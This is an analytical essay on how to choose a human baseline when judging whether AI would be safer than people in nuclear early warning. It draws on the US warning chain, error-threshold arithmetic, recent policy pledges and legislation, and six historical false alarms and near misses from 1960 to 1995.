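# Choosing a human baseline for AI safety comparisons: lessons from nuclear near misses

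## What is being compared when AI is called safer than people

A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people on a task, used to judge an AI system on the same task. Any claim that AI would make safer or less safe decisions than people needs a baseline, but people who make such claims often don't state one. For self-driving cars, the baseline might be the crash rate of human drivers, and for AI that reads medical scans, it might be the error rate of doctors reading the same scans.

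Nuclear command and control is a much harder case. It consists of the people, machines and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. Its history includes false alarms, which are warnings of attack when none was under way, and near misses, which are events that by at least one account could have led to nuclear use but did not. How close they came to nuclear use is often disputed. Some writers take this history as proof that people are too fallible to handle warnings unaided, and others as proof that only people could have got through it without nuclear use.

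Suppose a screen in a warning centre shows missiles rising from a rival's territory, and someone has only minutes to judge whether they are real. An engineer offers a program for that job and reports that it makes fewer mistakes than people do. To evaluate that claim, we need to know which people the program was compared with and on what task.

### Which people, doing which task

The smallest human baseline is one operator at a console, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. A larger one is a trained crew, whose members can question one another. A head of state is a different sort of baseline, one person who makes the final decision with little practice and no direct view of the sensors. The baseline can also be the whole organisation, including its second sensors, other command posts and telephone calls.

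An individual and an organisation can differ greatly in reliability, even when everyone in the organisation is equally good. Suppose three officers would each accept a given false alarm one time in ten, and the alarm goes forward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the organisation fails one time in a thousand. If all three are looking at the same corrupted display, it may fail nearly one time in ten. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. So a program that beats the average officer may still be much less reliable than the organisation the officer works in, or it may beat an organisation whose safeguards are less independent than they look.

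A safety comparison depends as much on the task as on the people the AI is compared with. Delegation, giving an AI system a defined part of a decision, can mean sorting alarms, advising on a response or authorising action. Sorting alarms comes closest to having a right answer that can be checked afterwards. Even this task soon requires more than sensor data, because a real launch may be a test or a research rocket. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including a clear ground truth for checking the output and enough time for people to review it. Judgements about an adversary's intent lack that ground truth, and recommending a course of action depends on them. A good score on sorting alarms is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would advise, and almost no evidence of how well it would authorise action.

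The human baseline also depends on the tools people have. Computers are already used throughout the nuclear enterprise, as Lin points out, so no warning centre has the unaided human that many comparisons assume. An officer with two independent sensor feeds and a working phone line is a stronger baseline than the same officer with one feed and no phone line.

The last choice is whether to compare typical, best or worst performance. The comparison is biased if it sets a program's average result against the most alarming human error on record, or its strangest failure against the calmest officer of the Cold War. For most jobs, comparing averages would be enough. With nuclear weapons, a single error could be catastrophic, so rare failures deserve more weight.

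### What would happen without the AI

The relevant baseline for deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI is the counterfactual one, meaning what would have happened in the same situations without the AI. Today's warning system combines people, machines and procedures, so the baseline is the performance of that whole system rather than of a person working alone.

The choice of baseline can reverse the comparison, as some invented numbers show. Suppose officers working from one sensor wrongly accept 20 of every 1,000 false alarms, and a program wrongly accepts 5. Compared with the officers alone, the program looks four times as safe. But suppose radar checks and conferences with other centres catch 19 of the officers' 20 errors, so the whole system accepts only 1 false alarm in 1,000. Replacing both the officers and the checks with the program would then produce five times as many errors.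 Replacing only the officers might reduce errors, if the checks still caught 19 in 20 of the program's mistakes.

They might not. Checks designed around the mistakes of officers may miss the different mistakes of a program, and officers may check less hard once a machine has spoken. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it, can use up part or all of the gain. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between two whole arrangements:

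change in risk = P(error | existing people, machines and procedures, with AI added) − P(error | existing people, machines and procedures)

A test of the program by itself supplies neither term.

### The US warning chain, step by step

The American chain from sensor to president shows what the existing mixture consists of.

Missile warning begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. Computers estimate where the rocket started and where it is heading. The data go to warning officers, mainly at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. If the officers think an indication might be a threat, they confer about it. An indication that they confer about is called an evaluated alarm.

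There are three levels of conference. In the first, the missile display conference, duty officers at the warning centre and other command posts compare what their instruments show. If the threat still looks possible, they convene a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. The third, the missile attack conference, brings in the president.

Meanwhile, the officers look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Ground radars send out radio waves and pick up the echo from a missile or warhead in flight. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so misleading light that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not affect a radar. Engineers call the requirement for both "dual phenomenology". It protects well against faults in one sensor, but much less well against faults in the computers and displays that carry both feeds. It also delays confirmation,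 since a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

The chain has very little time. A land-based intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to reach its target, as the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro noted in a debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. A missile from a submarine off the coast can arrive in about half that time or less. As a rough estimate, detection, confirmation and conferences take ten minutes, and it takes several more for an order to reach the launch crews and for the missiles to leave their silos. That leaves the president about ten minutes if the incoming missile is land-based, and almost none if it comes from the submarine.

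If the president does order a launch, the order is given by voice, not by pressing a button, and passes down a chain of officers who must confirm that it is genuine before acting on it. According to Lin, the chain is meant both to get an authorised order through to the weapons and to prevent a launch without one. The chain is therefore part of the human baseline too, although comparisons between AI and people seldom include it.

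The hurry comes largely from a nuclear planning option called launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them in their silos. A false alarm is most dangerous to a state that keeps this option open. Lin observes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch on warning and would run less risk from a mistaken report. The same officers with the same error rate would then be part of a safer system, so a human baseline measured under one nuclear posture does not automatically apply to another.

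### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever judges an alarm, person or machine, can accept a false alarm or miss a real attack. The two errors pull against each other. To see why, suppose that all the evidence boils down to one score, higher the more the signs resemble an attack, and that the judge declares an attack whenever the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Then:

false-alarm rate = P(score > *t* | no attack)

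miss rate = P(score ≤ *t* | attack)

Raising *t* lowers the first rate and raises the second. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 when there is no attack and on 3 when there is one, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1.5, the judge accepts about 7% of false alarms and misses about 7% of attacks. With the threshold at 3, the judge accepts only about 0.13% of false alarms but misses half of all attacks. The higher threshold makes the judge more cautious but no better at telling attacks from false alarms.

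Better evidence can reduce missed attacks without adding false alarms. If a second sensor moves the attack curve out to 5, the threshold of 3 still gives a false alarm rate of 0.13% but misses only about 2% of attacks. A safety comparison should establish whether an AI system achieves this kind of improvement or merely uses a different threshold. That requires both error rates, because a program that never declared an attack would have judged every false alarm in history correctly but would miss every real attack.

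Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. Write *C*<sub>F</sub> for the cost of acting on a false alarm, *C*<sub>M</sub> for the cost of missing a real attack, and *p* for the probability that the attack is real, given everything known. Treating the alarm as real risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>F</sub>, and dismissing it risks *pC*<sub>M</sub>. The first is the smaller only when

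*p* > *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>).

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 99 times as bad as failing to respond in time, the judge should be more than 99% sure an attack is real before launching. A country whose submarines could retaliate after a strike loses less by waiting, which lowers *C*<sub>M</sub> and raises the required certainty. People who disagree about how bad each error is can look at the same error rates and disagree about which judge is safer.

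The standard has to be stricter when real attacks are rare. If one alarm in 100,000 were a real attack, a judge who accepted one false alarm in a thousand would accept about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Nobody knows the true proportion. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the record contains many false alarms and no nuclear missile attacks. It provides some evidence of how often people accept false alarms, but no direct evidence of how often they would miss a real attack. Anyone who wants to train or test a machine faces the same gap.

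### What states would hand over, and what they rule out

Almost nobody argues for letting a machine decide on nuclear use. Lin knows of no serious proposal to entrust the launch decision to a computer, and both sides of the debate that Breaking Defense covered assumed that humans would keep authority over launch. Current proposals concern the steps before the decision. Lin's examples include combining sensor data that could signal an airborne attack, planning routes for cruise missiles before a conflict, and offering commanders options during one. Predictive maintenance, replacing parts shortly before they fail, has lower stakes.

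Warning is the most contested of these. Mineiro wants AI to classify launches and calculate flight paths faster, so that the president has more of the half hour to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, accepts that faster analysis could give leaders time to de-escalate but warns that it could also add false positives. Both could happen. Three extra minutes help only if the leader can use them to check the AI's report against another source.

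According to Lin, the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense described the field as off-limits to AI in the US military. Yet in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission and cited the analysis of vast data streams (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The command does much besides judging alarms, so the remark does not show that AI is part of the warning chain, but it suggests that AI is no longer off-limits everywhere around that chain.

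Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. France has endorsed similar wording. Britain promises human political control of its weapons at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is narrower than the American pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, although the United States and Russia voted against it.

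Lin finds such pledges useful but incomplete. The word "informing" in the American pledge seems to cover the warning process, but Lin considers it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data at all. If a fully automated system processed satellite and radar data and gave the president a confident recommendation, a human would still be in the loop but would have only the information the system supplied. Anyone comparing "AI with a human in the loop" against "people" should therefore ask what independent information the human has.

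The annual defence authorisation act, which sets US military policy, requires the Pentagon in its fiscal 2026 version to build a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year within the department. A tool built for a small group of warning officers could fall below that threshold however much depended on it. They also quote a January 2026 memorandum in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether this sweeping claim holds for a given system depends on what happens if the Pentagon waits. For nuclear warning, the present chain goes on working as it does now.

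The bill for fiscal year 2027 may go further. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near-miss events. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have done. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

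The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also under revision. The directive, last updated in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues cite a congressional analyst's reading that this does not require manual control, so a person may assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon and then leave it to operate by itself. Small Wars Journal reported that a memorandum from President Donald Trump on June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment of AI. The deadline fell in early September.

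## Six near misses: what people and machines each did

Six incidents turn up in almost every argument about whether people or machines handle nuclear warnings more safely. Five were false alarms, and the sixth took place on a submarine that had no warning system. To use any of them as evidence about people, we need to know what started it, what the machine reported, what each person did, which safeguards remained, and how good the evidence is. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. American officials wrote memoranda within days of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, while the Soviet and Russian cases rest mostly on what participants later chose to tell.

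### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In 1960 the United States was building a chain of huge radars that looked across the Arctic towards the Soviet Union. The first, at Thule in Greenland, had only just started work when it detected the rising moon on October 5, and NORAD's warning system indicated a massive missile attack. According to the computer scientist Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the system indicated the attack with 99.9% certainty.

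A radar works out an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. The usual explanation is that the computer matched each late echo to a recent pulse, and so put the moon, which is nearly 400,000 kilometres away, at a distance of a few thousand kilometres. Nothing had broken, but as Borning puts it, nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The 99.9% figure could only measure confidence among the explanations the designers had considered, which didn't include the moon.

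What people did that day is much less clear. In the best-known version, which John Hubbell told in *Reader's Digest* in 1961, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a surprise attack that day seem unlikely. If the story is accurate, Slemon used political knowledge that radar could not provide. But a popular magazine article is weak evidence of who said what in a command post. The National Security Archive is a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) draws on a formerly secret official history of the warning system and gives the episode one sentence, in which the moon's echoes generate a report of an attack and someone quickly recognises it as false.

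There was little else to check the report against, because the other radars in the chain weren't finished and the United States had no working network of warning satellites. But American retaliation still depended mainly on bombers, which commanders could call back after take-off. The documents establish the false alarm and its cause, but they don't show whether one officer's good sense or a routine call to the radar site caught it.

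### The submarine B-59, 1962

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges and grenades to make it surface. The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals a few days earlier, but the submarine's crew apparently never received it.

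The crew heard explosions near the hull, had no contact with Moscow, and had spent hours in extreme heat and foul air with the batteries running down. No machine reported an attack, so the crew had to work out for themselves whether a war had started.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, published his recollections in 2002. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be travelling on B-59. After that, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface. In the version that has since become famous, three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused to fire, but Orlov doesn't describe a vote.

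Arkhipov gave a different account in a talk in 1997, the year before he died. He said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, shone searchlights at the men on the bridge and fired bursts nearby. A captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight. In this account, the danger was a possible misunderstanding rather than an order that someone had to stop.

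Veterans also had different memories of what their orders allowed them to do with the torpedo, so it is hard to say which safeguards remained. Formal control lay with Moscow, which the submarine couldn't reach. American ships' logs are good evidence for the explosions and the time of surfacing, but not for what Savitsky said inside the submarine. Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear launch, or he may have helped to calm a man who would have calmed down anyway.

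### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The missiles on the screens were part of a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its new computers.

How the simulation got onto the live screens is still uncertain. Borning attributes it to human error, saying that someone had left a computer connected to the operational warning system while it was running test data. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running as a software test when it somehow crossed into the regular display. After four months of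 investigation, NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, told the Air Force's chief of staff that his investigators couldn't reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980) left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both".

In all these versions, though, the alarm stemmed from a human decision to run NORAD's development tests on the same computers that handled real warnings. NORAD officers had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test machine, as they later told Senator Gary Hart, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. NORAD got the money for a separate test facility after the alarm. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, put the cost at $16 million.

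The best early account of what people did is a memorandum that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote for President Jimmy Carter. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that the president see it. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none, and the warning satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and in less than six minutes the participants concluded that the attack was not real.

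As a result, ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post, an aircraft from which he could direct a nuclear war, also took off, but he was not aboard. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert.

Later accounts are often more dramatic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, published on an American military website, adds that the command centres notified the president and that Soviet forces responded in kind. Brown's memorandum contradicts both accounts on the nuclear forces. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but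 the memorandum was top secret and covered facts Carter could check, so it deserves more weight than summaries written decades later.

The most serious disagreement is over what NORAD concluded. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but reports that NORAD concluded no attack was under way. The second version fits better with Brown's account and with what NORAD's officers told Hart, that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. But these officers were defending their own performance. If NORAD did conclude, even briefly, that an attack was under way, then the command formally responsible for judging the warning misjudged it, and officers elsewhere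 corrected the error.

NORAD soon faced two similar situations. On March 5, 1980, during a test of a radar site that wasn't yet in service, a computer classified a simulated missile as real. The next day, a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was set wrongly. No forces reacted in either case. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the participants in the second test recognised the problem immediately because they had received 72 hours' notice and were connected by an open voice line.

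Even this small mistake is hard to attribute to anyone. According to one memorandum, the operator in Australia put the switch in the wrong position. According to another, written the same day, an operator at a base in Colorado had told the station to put it there.

### The failed chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, the display at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The night is unusually well documented, largely because two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated it and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

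SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. His instructions required this on any indication of attack, since bombers still on the ground could be destroyed. The screen then cleared, but soon it showed missiles again, this time land-based ones. A few minutes later, missiles also appeared on the Pentagon's display, but none ever appeared on NORAD's.

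The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200.

This small fault led to a warning of nuclear attack because the system was badly designed. Borning points out that the messages used none of the standard methods for detecting errors. In a typical method, the sender calculates a short check number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches the faulty part, or the number will match the corrupted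 version. NORAD afterwards added such a check, along with a program that compared what went into the message system with what came out. It also stopped using attack warnings as filler and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, which its officers had previously had no way to see.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers disbelieved the warning within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. Officers could discover the first and third only by comparing sources. An officer with only the SAC display would have had just the second reason, and not right away, because a jump from two missiles to 200 in a few seconds could look like the start of a large attack.

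The procedures also caused some of the commotion. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position, and the senior watch officer told its crew to stay there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

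Accounts differ on how long all this lasted. Borning says the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first report to Carter, says the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. In a later memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that the right people had recognised the false data within two or three minutes. So the officers may have needed three minutes to reach the right judgement and half an hour to undo the alert's effects. A baseline for human speed would differ by a factor of ten depending on which of these it measured.

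The fault recurred three days later, on the afternoon of June 6. NORAD had kept the system in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur and reveal its source, and had installed a software change that was supposed to catch it. The software didn't catch it in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This second alarm happened partly because people chose to leave suspect equipment connected to SAC. The General Accounting Office lists it as another threat assessment conference, probably by mistake. Hart and Goldwater don't list it as one, and according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, the officers contained the incident below that level.

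Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the false information from the electronics. The General Accounting Office called the failures preventable and blamed faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. These conclusions are compatible, because the people who recognised the false signs of a nuclear attack were not the people who had let a single chip generate them.

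The June 1980 false alarms also raised concern about the opposite error, failing to respond to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray signals. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, but the events of June 1980 don't show whether they would have.

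### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known account of what a person did during these alarms may be inaccurate. In his 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, a former CIA director who had served on the National Security Council staff, repeated a story he had heard from Brzezinski. In that story, Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Before calling the president, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm this. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

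Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 9, 1979. But documents published since show Odom dealing with night-time warnings on other dates. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon brought him into a conference about a missile that a radar had apparently detected off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Later that day, Odom (1979) described the call to Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, noting that the duty officers had considered a wider conference that would have included Brzezinski. Odom found the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He also monitored the conference of June 3, 1980, which began in the middle of the night.

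The details of Gates's story fit that June night at least as well as they fit November. The figure of 2,200 looks like an error from a chip that inserts twos, and Brown's report of June 1980 lists false counts of 200, 220 and 2,020. Three calls, with time to wait between them, would also be hard to fit into the less than six minutes that Brown gave for the November alarm. Perhaps Brzezinski or Gates combined the cause of one alarm with the timing of another. This doesn't prove that there was no call. But people use the story to show how close Carter came to having to decide and how well Brzezinski's caution worked, and a second-hand memory with an uncertain date is too weak to support either claim.

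### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected an American missile launch. It then reported four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the shift, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

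Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews, including some for David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. He thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he hadn't been certain. He had used knowledge of American strategy and of the computer itself that the computer did not have.

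Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepts Petrov's account of the night and thinks he deserves the praise, but disputes the popular claim that Petrov alone kept the alarm from leading to a Soviet launch. Podvig says that once the computer had classified the signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov thought. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above him, and only the people at the very top could decide to act.

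More fundamentally, Podvig disputes the popular story's assumption that Soviet policy was to launch on warning. In his account, Soviet planners intended to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because the country's geography gave them too little warning to do anything else. In the early 1980s they were working towards an option to launch while under attack, but under that option too they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The most the General Staff could have done in response to the alarm was issue a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate.

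This is a strong argument against the claim that the Soviet Union would have launched if Petrov had confirmed the warning. It is weaker as proof that there was no danger, because it describes what Soviet plans required, and nobody knows how frightened leaders would have used a confirmed report. Podvig himself says we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent.

The records aren't much help, because Petrov is the main witness to his own decision and one semi-official Russian account dates the episode to July, probably by mistake. His report was correct, but it was a single judgement, based partly on the principle that a real attack would be larger. An officer who always applied this principle would reject many false alarms but also miss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

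### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger and flew higher than the rockets they usually launched there. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long worried that a surprise attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high above the country to blind its radars, so even one missile could seem threatening to them.

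The radar had correctly detected a rocket. Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but through human error the Russian authorities did not pass the notice on to the radar crews.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a device for communicating with his military commanders, for the first time. By his account, he contacted them and they followed the rocket throughout its flight. Within minutes, the officers could see that it wasn't heading for Russia, and it came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

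Several things could still have kept Yeltsin from ordering a launch. He had advisers on the line, Russia had other sensors that could look for the rest of an attack, and the rocket's path made the warning less credible as the flight continued. There is no record of what the officers recommended or whether anyone discussed retaliation. The main evidence that the briefcase was used at all is Yeltsin's own statement, and he had reason to present himself as firmly in command during an unpopular war in Chechnya. The popular claim that he was minutes from ordering a nuclear strike is not well established, although the radar detection and the lost notice are.

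### Who erred, and who caught it

The table gives two codings of each case. The first attributes each error to whatever visibly failed and each catch to the people on duty. The second treats a badly designed machine as an error by the people who designed or approved it, and attributes a catch to an individual only if that person's judgement went beyond what the procedure required. The two alarms of June 1980 count as one case.

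| Case | Who erred, at first sight | Who erred, if bad design is human error | Who caught it, at first sight | Who caught it, without individual credit for procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | Machine | People: the designers left out the moon | People: officers at NORAD | Unclear | Good on the cause, thin on what people did |
| B-59, 1962 | People: signals not understood | People | Arkhipov | Arkhipov, disputed | Good on the American side, conflicting memories on board |
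| Test data, 1979 | People, probably | People | People: duty officers | Procedure: sensor checks and a conference | Strong, but nobody reproduced the fault |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Machine | People: no error checks on the messages | People: duty officers | Procedure: sensor checks and calls between command posts | Strong, with conflicting timings |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Machine | People: the design mistook sunlight for launches | Petrov | Petrov, with several command levels above him | Mainly one witness |
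| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | People: notice not passed on | People | People: Yeltsin and his officers | Procedure: tracking the rocket | Good on the launch, weak on the decision |

The same six events can be used to argue for keeping people or for replacing them, depending on how the events are coded. At first sight, machines made three of the errors, people made the other three, and people caught all six, which can be used to argue that people are the last safeguard against faulty machines. Under the second coding, people made all six errors and individuals caught at most two or three of them, which can be used to argue for replacing the people. The two catches still clearly credited to individuals are B-59 and the Soviet satellites, where the individual's importance is most disputed.

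The second coding is also inconsistent. If the designers of the message system are responsible for what the chip did, then the designers of the satellites and radars deserve credit for the independent data that exposed the error. People also wrote the procedures that brought the officers together to compare their screens. If we apply the rule evenly, people made and caught every error, so the tally can't help us decide whether to give a machine part of the work. It would be just as inconsistent to blame machines for their designers' mistakes while crediting people for everything their instruments showed them.

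For a decision about delegation, it is more useful to ask which part of each event an AI system would have replaced. If a program sorting alarms at SAC in June 1980 had received only NORAD's messages, it would have had the same false twos as the duty controller, and might or might not have flagged them. With direct access to the sensors, it would also have had the contradictory data that persuaded the officers, and might have detected the contradiction sooner. It would not have repaired the chip or added the missing error check in either case.

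In 1995, a program without the Norwegian notice would have had no more information about the rocket than the radar crew had, although a program that handled incoming notices might have prevented the alarm. On B-59, where there was no alarm to assess, Savitsky had to decide what the explosions meant and whether to use the torpedo. Hardly anyone proposes giving the second decision to a machine.

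## How near misses enter the record, and which are missing

People argue mostly about the famous near misses, which are not a representative sample. Measuring how well people handle warnings would require a record of every alarm, or a random sample of them, but researchers have compiled their lists from memoirs, leaks, newspaper reports and declassified documents. An incident reaches such a list because somebody noticed it, remembered it, released a document about it or thought it made a good story. The likelihood of some of these depends on how well people performed, and the resulting selection bias can make them look better or worse than they were.

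### What the collections count

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which they think misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use. *Too Close for Comfort*, their report for the London research institute Chatham House, leaves out accidents with weapons and losses of nuclear material. It also leaves out the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they attribute to deliberate hedging by both sides rather than misperception. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, averted disaster on several occasions.

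Only four of the 13 cases involve people judging whether a warning system had detected a real missile attack: the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. The rest include two crises between India and Pakistan, the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. These cases are relevant to the danger of nuclear weapons in general, but they help little in estimating how well officers tell false alarms from real ones.

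Lewis and colleagues chose their cases with a stated focus on human factors, such as prudent judgement, in preventing nuclear use. A list chosen this way will be full of prudent people, so nobody can use it to estimate how common prudence is.

Three years later, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais came to nearly the opposite view. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He judged that none of the incidents was a narrow escape and that they ranged from not so close to very distant.

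Part of this disagreement comes from the inclusion rules. Lewis and colleagues picked cases they thought were close. Tertrais examined cases that somebody had alleged were close, and a list of allegations is bound to contain more weak cases. Two people who agreed about every incident could still disagree about the typical one if one used the shorter list and the other the longer one.

The largest of the three collections is in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, including one that did, the Second World War. It sorts them into 14 scenarios, which range from deliberate escalation and nuclear terrorism to false alarms. Baum and colleagues declined to score how close each incident came to nuclear war, because that depends on subtle historical interpretation and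 experts disagree. As an example, they cite Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other.

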